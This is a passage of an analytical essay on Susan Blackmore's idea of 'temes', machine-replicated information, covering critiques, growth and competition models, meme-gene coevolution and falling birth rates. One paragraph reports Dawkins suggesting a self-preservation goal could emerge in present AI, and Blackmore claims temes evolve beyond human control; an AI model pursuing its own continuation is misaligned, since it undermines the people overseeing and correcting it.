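In the discussion beneath the 2010 essay, the roboticist Alan Winfield asked for a stricter definition, and Blackmore offered two. A teme is either "information copied, varied and selected by machine" or the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select digital information. Humans do not count as machines in either definition. We can therefore test whether something is a teme by asking whether its copying, variation or selection needs a human step.

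| | Copying | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed book | No, once someone starts the press | Yes, authors write it | Yes, publishers and readers choose |
| Computer virus | No, once someone releases it | Mostly yes, programmers write new versions | Partly, vulnerable machines and antivirus software decide much of it |
| Search engine in 2010 | No | Partly, software combines pages that people wrote | Partly, software ranks pages using people's links and searches |
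| Recommendation feed | No | Partly, people make many of the items | Partly, software chooses by what people watch |

The book clearly fails, and Blackmore uses it as her example of something that falls short. The virus copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It relies on systems that people built, but that shouldn't disqualify it, since a flu virus also relies on cells it didn't make. Its main weakness is that it produces little useful variation, because a random error in a program usually stops it working. Some viruses disguise themselves by scrambling their code afresh with each copy, but if the disguise is new every time, a successful one isn't inherited, and Lewontin's third condition fails. Blackmore counts "some worms and viruses that are abandoned by their creators" among the possible beginnings of temes, but they look more like very good copiers that have almost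 stopped evolving.

Blackmore's main example was search engines, but the case for them is weaker than it looks. She argued that for each request, the engine's own algorithms select items from a vast store and produce a new combination, so the software copies, varies and selects. But natural selection requires all three to happen within the same line of descent, and a page of search results is put together for one request and is not normally the parent of the next page. A better candidate for the replicator is a web page that people find through the engine and then copy or link to, and in 2010 people wrote most of those pages.

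Ilya Nosyrev, a reader who replied to her, came closer to a real case. He pointed out that some irrelevant pages reach the top of the rankings because their structure and keywords happen to suit the algorithm, and that even junk text generated by a program can do this. If a program wrote thousands of such pages, checked which ones ranked well and based the next batch on those, a machine would carry out all three steps on one lineage. Blackmore's list includes automatically generated spam websites, and they fit her definition better than the search engine does. But somebody still runs the program for money and would switch it off if it stopped making a profit.

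It is hard to decide what counts as a human step in a recommendation feed. Nguyen-Robertson reports in *Memes and Tremes* that Blackmore, in a 2018 talk in Melbourne, gave the example of Amazon and Google software that filters, varies and selects adverts to suit each user's history. The software picks each advert by predicting what a person will click on, so human taste still determines much of the selection. The feed is a fast way of spreading memes if viewers count as the selectors, but it is close to a teme machine if they are only the environment to which the adverts adapt, as broth is for bacteria. Blackmore's definitions don't settle which it is, but replacing the viewers with programs would make it a teme machine.

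Blackmore made this distinction herself in 2010, when a reader described the pleasure of following links from one article to the next. She replied that he was still the one "wanting and choosing the information", and that the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar digging for their own purposes. AI agents now search for and copy information all day, but usually for a task that someone has set.

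Winfield's laboratory in Bristol already had small robots that arguably passed the test. They imitated one another's movements and sounds, their imperfect sensors made the copies vary, and each robot chose which observed behaviours to perform. Winfield reported that traits persisted over many rounds of imitation. Blackmore agreed that the robots might be among the first teme machines under her first definition, but not under her second, because they didn't copy digital information. Their batteries lasted about an hour and a half. A system can therefore pass the test without threatening anyone, so passing it is weak evidence that temes will displace genes.

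### How sure she has been

In 2010 Blackmore guessed that the amount of information that machines truly copied, varied and selected was "tiny but growing". In 2014 she asked whether any information yet went through the whole process without human intervention, and answered, "I do not know." A year later, in a Guardian article that Adom Online reprinted as *It's too late to give machines ethics*, she said that temes were "already evolving way beyond our control", with Google as a prime example. By the Melbourne talk, according to Nguyen-Robertson, independence from humans was "now a reality", although Blackmore's abstract for it, *Memes and Tremes* (2018), said only that a third replicator was "already emerging".

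Technology changed between 2010 and 2018, but Blackmore's evidence changed much less than her confidence. The Guardian article adds that other software can use Google and pass on what it finds, and that some programs mix parts of other programs in new ways. She says most of the new variants will die out, but any that get copied will spread. This describes how temes could evolve, but she gives no example of a variant that arose this way and spread.

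Blackmore explains the lack of examples by saying that people would not know about such information "by definition". It would be like dark matter, detectable only by the energy and computing power it used. But her definition doesn't imply this. It requires that machines do the copying, varying and selecting, and a person can watch a process without taking part in it, as biologists do with bacteria. People can also search a computer's storage. She had a better response in 2010, when she asked whether anyone could find out how much storage this kind of information takes up.

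### Only memes in a new medium?

Many readers in 2010 asked why temes weren't simply more memes. The blog post *Susan Blackmore's "temes"* (2010), on On Memetics, traces the question to her definition of a meme as whatever people copy by imitation. That definition leaves out everything that disks and tape recorders copy, so she needed a new word, which people who call any unit of culture a meme don't need. The post adds that an idea can pass from a person to a machine and back to a person, and that it would be awkward to call it a meme, then a teme, then a meme again.

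Hans-Cees Speel, who had written on memetics himself, made the related point that institutions also do things nobody foresaw or wanted, so he couldn't see what was special about machines that get out of hand. Blackmore replied that she had gone "round and round for many years" on this question before settling it by going back to first principles. She concluded that a new evolutionary process needs a new way of copying information, with variation and selection, not just a new kind of information. In an institution, people still do the copying, varying and selecting. For the same reason, she rejected Nosyrev's proposal to count stone tools or cars as temes, because an axe does not copy axes.

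Her reply gives a clear rule, but it doesn't account for information that moves from people to machines and back. A joke can pass through a server and a translation program and end up being told in a pub, but a gene cannot turn into a tune and then back into a gene. The step from memes to temes is therefore less like the step from genes to memes than she suggests. On Memetics seems to be right about the terminology.

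Even if temes are only memes that machines copy, some memes may one day no longer need brains, and that is the part of Blackmore's forecast that matters for genes. The objection does imply, however, that people's tastes will keep influencing which memes spread as long as the memes that machines copy also pass through human minds.

### Wilkins and Novella

John Wilkins, who also doubted that culture is digital, had a more basic objection to the third replicator. He argues on Evolving Thoughts that even DNA copies nothing without a cell around it. When he helped with a school project to extract DNA, it sat in the test tube and slowly decayed. Wilkins therefore prefers the philosopher James Griesemer's term *reproducer*, for a material thing that resembles its parents because they produced it, and that goes through a whole cycle of development. On this view the third replicator, if it exists,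 is one more population of reproducers. Every species is a new way for things to evolve, and Wilkins suspects that people give this one special status because it comes from humans.

He is right that the numbering proves nothing. Blackmore acknowledges that simpler molecules may have come before genes, which would make temes at least fourth, and her theory doesn't imply that each replicator must be more powerful than the last. But "one of many" goes too far, because a file doesn't inherit through DNA as even a new species of beetle does.

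His emphasis on the whole system is more damaging to the forecast. A file that spreads across a million computers has not reproduced the computers, the chip factories or the power stations. Like flu, it can still evolve, but it needs something else to keep making its hosts. This makes Blackmore's second threshold, machines that build machines, much more important than she usually suggests.

The neurologist Steven Novella was friendlier to the idea. In *Memes and the Singularity*, Novella (2009) thought that Blackmore was "on to something" and compared her idea with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of runaway technological progress. He worried that nobody could say when a third replicator had arrived. Programs already passed search results to other programs, but he thought the cycle was incomplete without humans, who give the information its context and use. He asked whether computer viruses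 counted, and whether a third replicator had to wait for true AI. He added that if people joined their brains to their machines, humans might always remain part of the cycle.

Blackmore had already conceded in *Dangerous Memes* that the boundary is vague, writing that the point at which machines deserve the new name "may never be precisely pinned down". That seems fair, since life probably had no precise starting point either. She later said that Kurzweil emphasises intelligence while she is thinking of replicators, and for the same reason she doesn't think machines have to understand anything before temes can exist. Novella's point about use is harder to answer. If people use the results and drop whatever they find useless, they are still selecting, however many programs handled the information first.

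### Dawkins on AI in 2026

Dawkins returned to the subject of machines fifty years after he coined "meme", but his main question was about consciousness. In *When Dawkins met Claude*, an essay for UnHerd, Dawkins (2026) described long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and asked what more it could take to convince people that such machines are conscious. The version that the blog Kottke linked to was headlined "Is AI the Next Phase of Evolution? Claude Appears to Be Conscious" and quoted Dawkins as saying that these beings are "at least as competent as any evolved organism".

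Being competent is different from being a replicator. A chatbot could be brilliant and conscious and still leave no copies that differ because of anything it did, while a computer virus copies itself without being competent at anything else. By November Dawkins was less sure even about consciousness, and told Hoskin in *Dawkins's leap of faith* that he had "perhaps foolishly" stuck his neck out. He also granted that humans are products of embryology and evolution, while the machines are products of human design. This is nearly the opposite of Blackmore's 2015 claim that "evolution, not intelligent design" is shaping how machines will think.

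Another of his remarks bears more directly on temes. In August the Japanese news site BigGo Finance (2026) reported him as saying that a goal of self-preservation could emerge in something like present AI, though he was sceptical of predictions about the direction of AI's evolution. Blackmore's argument doesn't require machines to have that goal, since replicators can spread without motives.

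## What faster copying does and does not achieve

The most obvious advantage of a teme over a gene is speed. A computer copies a file in seconds, while a human generation takes nearly thirty years. In Lewontin's flask of bacteria, the faster strain won, but both strains lived in the same broth. Genes and temes mostly don't share resources, so faster copying doesn't by itself imply that temes will outcompete genes.

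### Growth rates

How fast a replicator multiplies depends on the number of copies that one copy leaves after a generation, *R* (counting the original if it survives), and on the length of the generation, *T*. Its growth rate is

*r* = ln(*R*) / *T*.

Suppose that people have 2.4 children who grow up. Each child inherits half of a parent's genes, so a gene in the parent leaves 1.2 copies on average. With a generation of 28 years, *r* is about 0.0065 per year, and the number of copies doubles in 106 years. Now suppose that everyone who has a certain file sends it to one new person a day. *R* is then 2 and *T* is one day, so *r* is about 253 per year, about 39,000 times the gene's rate.

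After 33 days there would be 8.6 billion copies of the file, more than one for every person alive, and its growth would stop because there would be nobody left to reach. The human lineage would have grown by 0.06 per cent in that time, and the file would not have prevented the lineage from growing further. The file's growth rate would only have determined how soon it reached its limit.

A short generation speeds up a replicator's decline when *R* is below 1, because ln(*R*) is then negative. Suppose nine in ten readers of a chain letter pass it on within an hour, each to one person, and the rest never do. The number of active copies then halves every six and a half hours. A family recipe that leaves an average of 1.01 copies every 28 years will outlast it.

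### Competing for the same thing

A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could go through more than 700,000 generations in one of ours, and bacteria have had this advantage for as long as there have been people. Most of the bacteria in a human gut fill the space available and then replace themselves. Parasites take more from their hosts, but they also depend on them. *Beyond Mortality* (Abbate, Kada and Lion, 2015) gives the textbook measure of a parasite's success: the average number of new infections that one infected host causes in an otherwise uninfected population. If that number is two, the infection stops growing once half of the hosts are no longer susceptible, however quickly the parasite copies itself inside each host.

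This protects hosts only as long as the parasite has no other host species. A parasite that also lives in a second species can keep infecting the first even when the first becomes rare. Temes would be in that position if machines could keep copying them without people.

A standard model from ecology, due to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, separates the effect of speed from the effect of sharing a resource. In a simple version, two replicators are present in amounts *N*₁ and *N*₂, which change according to

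d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁[1 − (*N*₁ + *cN*₂)/*K*₁]

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂[1 − (*N*₂ + *cN*₁)/*K*₂].

For each replicator, *K* is the largest amount that its surroundings can support when the other is absent. The overlap *c* runs from 0, when the two use entirely different resources, to 1, when each unit of one displaces a unit of the other.

If the first replicator has the larger *K*, a few copies of the second can still multiply after the first has reached its limit, provided *cK*₁ is less than *K*₂. Both therefore survive if *c* is below *K*₂/*K*₁, and above that the first excludes the second. Neither growth rate appears in the condition. If *K*₁ is 100 and *K*₂ is 60, an overlap of 0.3 leaves them at about 90 and 33. The second replicator has lost nearly half of what it would have had alone, but it survives. At an overlap of 0.6 or more it disappears, even if it copies itself a thousand times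 faster than the first.

The fast bacteria won because their broth never ran short. Once a shared resource runs short, success depends on how fast each competitor can grow on what is left. For example, two programs might have to pay for their own electricity. One doubles every hour but can't cover its costs when power is above 10 cents a unit, while the other doubles once a day and can afford 20 cents. The fast program takes over at first, but both bid up the price as they expand, and at 10 cents the fast program stops growing. The slow one keeps growing and pushes the price towards 20 cents, and the fast one dies out.

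Speed can decide the outcome only between replicators that use the same limited resource, and only if the faster one is still growing when that resource is scarce. Genes need food, land and years of parents' time, while files need storage, chips and electricity. Most files therefore use almost none of the resources that genes need, though this overlap would grow if data centres began to outbid people for land and energy. Whether they do depends on wages and on who owns the machines. The overlap is already larger for memes that take up time and money their carriers would otherwise have spent on children.

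### Memes that cost their hosts children

Suppose that a meme reduces the number of children its carriers have by a fraction *s*. Take a population of constant size, in which each person without the meme leaves one grown child (two per couple), and assume for simplicity that carriers marry each other. A carrier then leaves 1 − *s* children, and a fraction *b* of them take up the meme. Each carrier also converts *β* unrelated people per generation. While the meme is rare, almost everyone a carrier meets is unconverted, so *β* stays roughly constant and the meme spreads if

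*b*(1 − *s*) + *β* > 1.

If carriers have 40 per cent fewer children (*s* = 0.4) and half of those children take up the meme (*b* = 0.5), the first term is 0.3, so *β* must exceed 0.7. With no loss of fertility, *β* would still have to exceed 0.5. The lower fertility therefore means that each carrier must make only 0.2 more converts on average, which isn't much for an idea that people can broadcast.

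If *β* is zero, the meme can't spread, because neither *b* nor 1 − *s* can be more than 1. Models of parasites have the same structure. *Should sex-ratio distorting parasites abandon horizontal transmission?* models a parasite that passes only from mothers to their young. The parasite invades only if an infected female leaves more infected daughters than an uninfected female leaves uninfected ones. When a disease also spreads horizontally, the contributions of the two routes add up, as in *Stability, Bifurcation and Chaos Analysis of Vector-Borne Disease Model*, which applies the method to Rift Valley fever.

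The condition changes a little if the population is growing or shrinking. If people without the meme leave *g* children each, the meme's share of the population rises when *bg*(1 − *s*) + *β* is greater than *g*. With *g* at 0.8, the same *s* and *b*, and *β* at 0.6, the number of carriers would fall by 16 per cent every generation, but the meme would still gain share because the number of non-carriers would fall by 20 per cent.

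As a meme becomes common, its carriers have fewer people left to convert, and this can favour a milder version of it. Suppose a strict version of a creed has *s* = 0.4 and *β* = 1, while a relaxed version has no effect on fertility and *β* = 0.75, with *b* at 0.5 for both. When both are rare, each strict believer leaves 1.3 believers and each relaxed one leaves 1.25, so the strict version spreads faster. Once a third of the population has been converted to one or the other, *β* falls by a third for both, and each strict believer leaves about 0.97 believers while each relaxed one leaves 1. Ignoring any change in the size of the population, the strict version then declines and the relaxed one holds steady. The two programs gave the same result, except that here the scarce resource is unconverted people.

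*The adaptive evolution of virulence* reviews theory and experiments on parasites and describes this effect in general terms. Theory predicts that parasites with both routes of transmission will evolve to do less harm, whichever route is more common, because the more hosts they infect, the more they depend on the hosts' offspring. If memes work the same way, the ones that harm their carriers most should do best while they are new. A steady supply of new memes could keep fertility low even if each one became milder with age, so the theory gives only a modest reason to think that memes would not outcompete genes.

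A meme that reduces births need not reduce the population either. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* summarises an earlier model by Fogarty and colleagues in which a trait that lowers fertility but improves survival can spread to everyone while the population grows. The *s* in the spread condition must therefore be based on the number of children who survive to adulthood, because counting only births would overstate it.

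### Celibacy

For a meme that makes its carriers celibate, *s* is 1 and the first term vanishes. The condition becomes *β* > 1, so each celibate has to recruit more than one unrelated person per generation, and how well parents teach their children no longer matters. The simplest models of parasites are similar. Abbate and colleagues explain that if a parasite passes only between unrelated hosts, its success depends on how well it transmits and how long its hosts live, not on how many offspring they have. Sterilising the host does not harm such a parasite, and benefits it if sterile hosts live longer or meet more of their own kind.

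Dawkins's story of the priest needs the same sort of benefit. A married priest with the normal number of children passes on his religion to *b* of them as well as to his converts. Celibacy helps the religion only if it wins him more than *b* extra converts. If *b* is 0.5, that is one extra convert for every two priests, which seems plausible for a full-time preacher, but nobody has measured it. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews a related explanation for small families in general, which is that people who have had fewer children to gain or keep a prestigious position are also the people whom others copy.

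Celibates can keep recruiting indefinitely only if other people have enough children. If a third of adults were celibate, the remaining couples would need three surviving children each to keep the population constant, and if half were, they would need four. Abbate and colleagues note that when parasites spread mainly among neighbours, selection can favour parasites that only partly sterilise their hosts, since the offspring of infected hosts are the next hosts. Religions that demand celibacy of monks and nuns but encourage everyone else to have families at least fit this pattern.

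Celibacy may not be bad for genes. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 530 households of Tibetan farmers and herders in western China, where parents had sometimes sent a son to the monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and men with a monk for a son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men with only lay sons. This is probably because a monk does not compete with his brothers for the family's land and herds. If the monk's departure caused the difference, *s* is 1 for the monk but negative for his father, whose genes gained. In the paper's mathematical model, selection favours celibacy only when the parents make the decision and not the boy.

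A published reply, *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, disputes the conclusion. It objects, among other things, that Micheletti and colleagues counted children in most of their comparisons but used age at first birth, a weak measure of reproductive success, for the monks' sisters-in-law. Another problem is that families that could spare a son may have been wealthier to begin with, and the researchers could measure wealth only in 2017, long after many of the monks had left home.

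*Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) tests for the same pattern across 352 societies. Celibacy was most common in monogamous societies and where families passed on wealth, especially land, as expected if it reduced competition between siblings. The link with monogamy was fairly strong. The link with inherited land was less certain, with an 89 per cent probability that it ran in the predicted direction. A comparison of societies also can't show that any family ended up with more descendants. Still, celibacy, the standard example since 1976 of a meme that prevails over genes, may often be a way for parents to favour some of their children over others.

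### Can genes keep up?

Even fast copying produces no evolution if it makes no errors. But memes do change, and if they change much faster than genes can respond, genes might lose influence over what evolves next, even if people have as many children as before.

Bull, Holland and Blackmore tested this idea with a computer model in *On Meme-Gene Coevolution* (2000). They represented the genes as a string of 64 switches and the memes as another string of 64. Each switch's contribution to fitness depended on its own setting, some other switches in its string, and *C* switches in the other string. These contributions were drawn at random. In each round, the program flipped one switch and kept the change if it raised the fitness of that string. The researchers varied the number of meme rounds per gene round and ran the model for 5,000 gene rounds.

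When *C* was low, the speed of the memes had no significant effect on either side. Once *C* was above about two, the genes began to suffer even while they were still evolving thirty times faster than the memes. By the time the memes were evolving ten times faster than the genes, the genes had effectively stopped improving, and with strong dependence they did about as well as a random walk. The memes kept gaining until they were evolving about thirty times faster than the genes, after which extra speed made no difference. This happens because a slow replicator barely changes while a fast one adapts to it, whereas the slow one is always adapting to conditions that have already changed.

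In a second version, genes could block a share of the meme changes that harmed them, much as an immune system blocks infections. Blocking enough of these changes restored gene evolution. Against fast memes, moderate blocking helped little, and genes gained a lasting benefit only when they blocked more than about 70 per cent of the harmful changes.

The model supports Blackmore's view that fast memes can outrun genes, but only when the two substantially affect each other's fitness. Its random values may exaggerate the harm, since they rule out memes that are useful to genes on the whole. Nothing in the model is born or dies, so when gene evolution "stops", the genes are badly adapted but no less numerous. Bull and colleagues also left out learning during a lifetime, which might let people adjust to new memes without any genetic change. They mention a simulation by Michael Best in which genes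 and culture had directly opposed goals, and genetic evolution combined with individual learning beat culture.

### Measured rates of change

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in archaeological objects, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 in animal bodies. Change looks faster over short periods because ups and downs partly cancel over long ones, so he compared the two over equal intervals. Over one year, a typical technology changed by 2.2 per cent and a typical animal trait by 1.4 per cent. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42 per cent and 6 per cent.

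Culture is faster on these figures, but by far less than the 39,000 times that separated the shared file from the human lineage. Perreault thinks the real gap may be larger, because archaeologists often can't tell a rapid change in a people's tools from the arrival of a different people, and such cases are probably missing from his data. He also cautions that the result may not extend to institutions or modern information technology.

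Lambert and colleagues (2020) found an even smaller gap for modern culture. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they measured features of 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. On average, these features, which included loud guitars and the length of a car's wheelbase, changed at about the same rate as the bodies of Darwin's finches and some well-studied moths and snails. Armand Leroi, a co-author, attributes this to a love of the familiar. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, then sounds fresh again and comes back.

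In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected to the choice of animals. Their generations last about a year, he said, so culture that keeps pace with them is evolving far faster than a species with our generation time would. Leroi replied that a pop song also has a generation of about a year, if its offspring are the songs it inspires, but he agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects evolved faster than human biology. Perreault's comparison is the relevant one for the contest between memes and human genes. Leroi also conceded that the study had no data on computers or phones, which he expected to be evolving very fast, and these are the technologies closest to temes.

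In popular music, the speed of copying and the speed of change can differ widely. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums topping the charts rose over three decades from about a dozen a year to about 40. Albums used to take more than a month to reach number one, but now they either debut there or never reach it. Listeners were replacing their favourites about three times as often, but over much of the same period the music itself changed no faster than finches' beaks evolve.

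### People and language models in one population

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could alter these rates, because they both absorb memes from people and produce new versions of them. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, argue that machines can now copy memes cheaply and quickly and recombine them on a large scale, and that the results need no longer suit human interests. They outline a model of a mixed population of people and language models. A meme's share *x*ᵢ of everything that the two produce changes according to

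d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*) + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ⱼᵢ.

The first term represents selection. Meme *i* gains if its fitness *f*ᵢ, or how readily it spreads, is above the average *F*. The second term adds the copies of other memes that turn into meme *i*, and the third subtracts the copies of meme *i* that turn into others. The rate at which meme *j* turns into meme *i* is *M*ᵢⱼ.

Changes of this kind can cancel an advantage in speed. Suppose phrase A spreads 5 per cent a week faster than phrase B, but paraphrasing turns 2 per cent of the copies of A into B each week and never turns B into A. A then settles at 60 per cent of all copies. If paraphrasing converts 5 per cent or more, A disappears, even though it still spreads faster than B.

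In the model, the rates of change depend on memory. People and language models each have an exposure *E*ᵢ to each meme, which follows

d*E*ᵢ/d*t* = *α*(*Nx*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ),

where *N* is the total output of text and other material, and *α* is the rate of forgetting. Solé and colleagues assume that *α* is higher for people than for language models. If it were 0.7 per week for people and 0.007 for models, a phrase that everyone stopped using would lose half its hold on people in a week and half its hold on models in about two years. The rate at which one meme turns into another is then

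*M*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᴴ*μ*ᴴᵢⱼ*E*ᴴⱼ + *w*ᴸ*μ*ᴸᵢⱼ*E*ᴸⱼ,

where H stands for humans and L for language models, *μ* measures how similar the two memes are, and *w* is the influence of each group. Both groups mostly produce variations on what they have seen often, and language models go on doing so for longer.

In the equations, language models' long memory cannot bring old memes back. Remembered exposure is multiplied by the meme's current share, so a phrase that nobody produces any more generates no variants, however well the models retain it. While a fading phrase is still in use, the long memory makes it turn into other phrases faster. The equations also assume smooth forgetting, which only roughly describes a language model, since its stored knowledge stays largely fixed between rounds of training and then changes all at once.

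Solé and colleagues give no simulations or estimates of the quantities, so the framework doesn't yet predict which memes would win. It also gives each meme a single fitness across the whole population, so it can't represent the case that matters most for temes, a meme that spreads well among machines and badly among people. The equations also leave out births, deaths and harm to the host. To find out whether such memes would displace genes, one would have to add the *s*, *b* and *β* of the spread condition and measure them in real families.

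## Falling birth rates as a test of memes against genes

Birth rates are a good place to test whether memes can spread at the expense of genes. Families are having fewer children almost everywhere, and this is the best existing case of culture working against genetic reproduction. An animal population with plenty of food and few early deaths normally grows, but people in rich countries have both and don't have enough children to replace themselves. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, the economist Robin Hanson calls this the clearest example of a maladaptive cultural trend.

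### How far births have fallen

Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world average at about five births per woman in 1950 and a little above two today. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where the average is below two. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gave the world figure as 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Its national figures for 2025, reported in Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*, range from 0.8 in South Korea to 5.9 in Somalia and Chad, with China at 1 and the United States, Britain and France at 1.5 to 1.6.

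Newer counts are lower. Singapore recorded 0.87 births per woman in 2025, down from 1.24 a decade earlier (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think humanity is now probably below replacement for the first time. Replacement is about 2.1 where few children die, and they put it at about 2.2 worldwide. In recent data from 37 countries, births were 9.3 per cent below what the United Nations had projected. They expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations (2024) expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

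Even on the lower forecast, the population keeps rising for thirty years. So far, falling birth rates have only kept human genes from multiplying as much as food, medicine and wealth would have allowed.

Having fewer children would not harm the parents' genes if it led to more descendants later. Parents who concentrate their resources on one or two children might end up with more great-grandchildren, much as Tibetan families may gain by sending a son to the monastery. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this in a modern industrial society and found that small families raised their descendants' social position but left fewer descendants. Colleran likewise found no evidence that small families turn their advantages into extra offspring. Low fertility therefore seems to be bad for the genes of the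 people who choose it, at least over the few generations studied.

### Careers and prestige

Richerson and Boyd attribute falling birth rates to the way people choose whom to copy. Modern economies need managers, politicians and other professionals, and competition for these posts is fierce. People who put off marriage and children to study have an advantage. Those who succeed gain prestige, and others copy them. This spreads the beliefs that helped them succeed, even though those beliefs lead to smaller families. Hanson quotes this account at length in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. The account doesn't require anyone to admire small families. For example, a girl may pick up her teacher's love of study and realize only at 38 that it has left her time for just one child.

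Several of the models Colleran reviews show how this could work. In one, by Ihara and Feldman, parents are slightly inclined to pass on a preference for education. As education spreads, children learn more from teachers and less from their parents, so a preference for small families spreads faster than it could within families alone. Kendal and colleagues found that a preference for contraception can spread even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a large-family norm. In a model by Borenstein and colleagues, several groups are linked, and the less educated ones pick up small-family preferences from the others. This fits the historical record, in which educated groups were usually the first to have fewer children and their neighbours followed at lower levels of development.

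These models assume that high-status people have fewer children, which is becoming less true. Doepke, Hannusch and Kindermann, in *The Economics of Fertility*, report that in high-income countries the link between higher income and fewer children has flattened and in some cases reversed. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that births are now falling mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. If people copied the family sizes of the rich, births in the richest countries should be recovering. Richerson and Boyd could reply that people copy the careers of high-status professionals, not their family sizes. Professionals can pay for childcare, so people who go through the same long training but earn less may end up with fewer children than the professionals they copy. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

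### Drift or parasites?

Hanson sees falling birth rates as part of a larger problem, which he calls *cultural drift*. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his argument that cultural evolution still works well for things people can vary individually, such as technology and business methods. It works less well for norms about marriage, status and children, which a whole society shares and one person can hardly change alone. On his account, these norms used to improve because there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and those with bad norms tended to die out. The peasant cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and those into a single elite culture. Wealth and peace now keep nearly every culture alive, while activists and status contests change norms faster than ever. With so little variety and selection, he argues, norms move away from those that sustain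 a population.

Tim Tyler, the meme enthusiast who had defended memetics against Edmonds, objected to the word "drift". In *The demographic transition revisited* (2024), he points out that biologists use it for change without selection, and he sees plenty of selection here. People have limited time and energy, so what they spend on learning and spreading memes they can't spend on babies. Like Blackmore, he thinks that memes have become more harmful as more of them come from outside the family, and he concludes that more and more of them are parasites. His earlier post *Memes and the demographic transition* (2011) adds that influential people broadcast their ideas while parents are busy with their children, so a meme that keeps its carriers childless also makes them better at spreading it.

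Tyler is right about the word, since Hanson's own list of causes includes a form of selection: status contests, in which some norms spread faster than others because of who holds them. But the two accounts are compatible. Selection among memes within a culture could favour a norm that reduces births, while selection between cultures, which might once have removed that norm, is now too weak to do so.

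Tyler has a harder time showing that memes gain from the fall in births. By the spread condition, a meme that rarely passes from parent to child loses almost nothing when births fall, but it gains only if people with fewer children win more converts. Otherwise the fall in births is a side effect. Tyler's evidence is that educated people have fewer children and the Amish have many, which every account here predicts. In *The infertility epidemic* (2025) he also suspects viruses and says that any parasite would fit his hypothesis, which makes it very hard to refute. His 2024 post also describes memes as "actively and deliberately" sabotaging human fertility, although memes cannot plan.

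### Misfiring desires

The "misfiring" account explains falling birth rates without a contest between replicators. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and status, and for most of history those desires produced children without anyone having to want a particular number of them. Contraception separates sex from births, and two centuries is too short for genes to respond. Hanson lists other habits that may have misfired in the same way. For example, pensions have replaced children as security in old age, and entertainment now competes with children for attention.

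He combines this with his own theory, since weaker selection between cultures would also slow the correction of habits that have misfired. He estimates that a correction which once took 50 years would now take about 275, but this figure is the median answer from five language models he asked, so it is little more than a guess.

If misfiring explains most of the fall, birth rates are weak evidence about memes. Genes would be losing because people evolved for conditions that no longer exist, rather than because a second replicator had beaten them. Contraception can't be the whole explanation, though. Colleran notes that withdrawal, which needs no technology, was critical in many countries' fertility declines, and that in sub-Saharan Africa people who use contraceptives often have more children than people who don't. A new method mainly helps people who already want to limit or delay births,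 so we still need to explain why so many now want small families.

### Telling the explanations apart

Records of who has how many children won't settle this, because the rival theories often predict the same thing about individuals. Colleran uses education as an example. It takes up years in which women might have had children, and it raises the wages they would give up by staying at home. It also exposes them to new ideas. A correlation between schooling and small families therefore supports nearly everybody. The accounts do disagree about some other things:

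- If people copy the family sizes of those with prestige, births should follow those families with a delay. Where the rich now have more children than the poor, everyone else's births should start to rise within a generation or so.
- If memes spread by preventing births, then among people who share a belief, those with fewer children should pass it on to more outsiders, by enough to make up for the children they never taught.
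- If old desires are misfiring, births should depend on whether people have contraceptives, pensions and screens, and hardly at all on whom they know.
- If Hanson is right, small rival communities that can still fail should correct low fertility sooner than large nations do.

Researchers have made some progress on the third of these. Colleran reports that studies of social networks gave mixed results in populations where births had only begun to fall, but found strong effects of the kind social learning predicts later in the transition, including in rural Poland. Misfiring therefore probably doesn't fully explain the fall in birth rates. Testing Tyler's claim would need data on how many people each carrier converts.

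Richerson and Boyd call the Amish and the Hutterites exceptions that prove the rule, because both groups are fairly wealthy and still have large families. This is evidence against the idea that wealth alone reduces births. But it doesn't settle which other explanation is right, because a community that limits schooling, careers, outside media and contact with strangers has removed the causes proposed by several theories at once.

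Cost may also help explain falling birth rates. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the usual explanations, including housing and women's education, fits the worldwide pattern. They suggest that modern life, built around large organisations and formal credentials, makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. A small change in behaviour would be enough, because children come in whole numbers and a few couples stopping one child earlier can lower the average considerably.

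If money were the main obstacle, though, large subsidies should help more than they have. Aris reports that Singapore, which has fewer than 30,000 births a year, has set aside nearly S$7 billion (US$5.5 billion) for marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year. That is over S$230,000 per newborn, although much of it presumably goes to families with older children. Geruso and Spears find that such policies can greatly affect annual birth figures without substantially changing how many children women have over their lives.

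Costs and copied norms probably both contribute to falling birth rates. The evidence is weakest for the claim that memes spread because they prevent births, which is the claim that would most help Blackmore's forecast.

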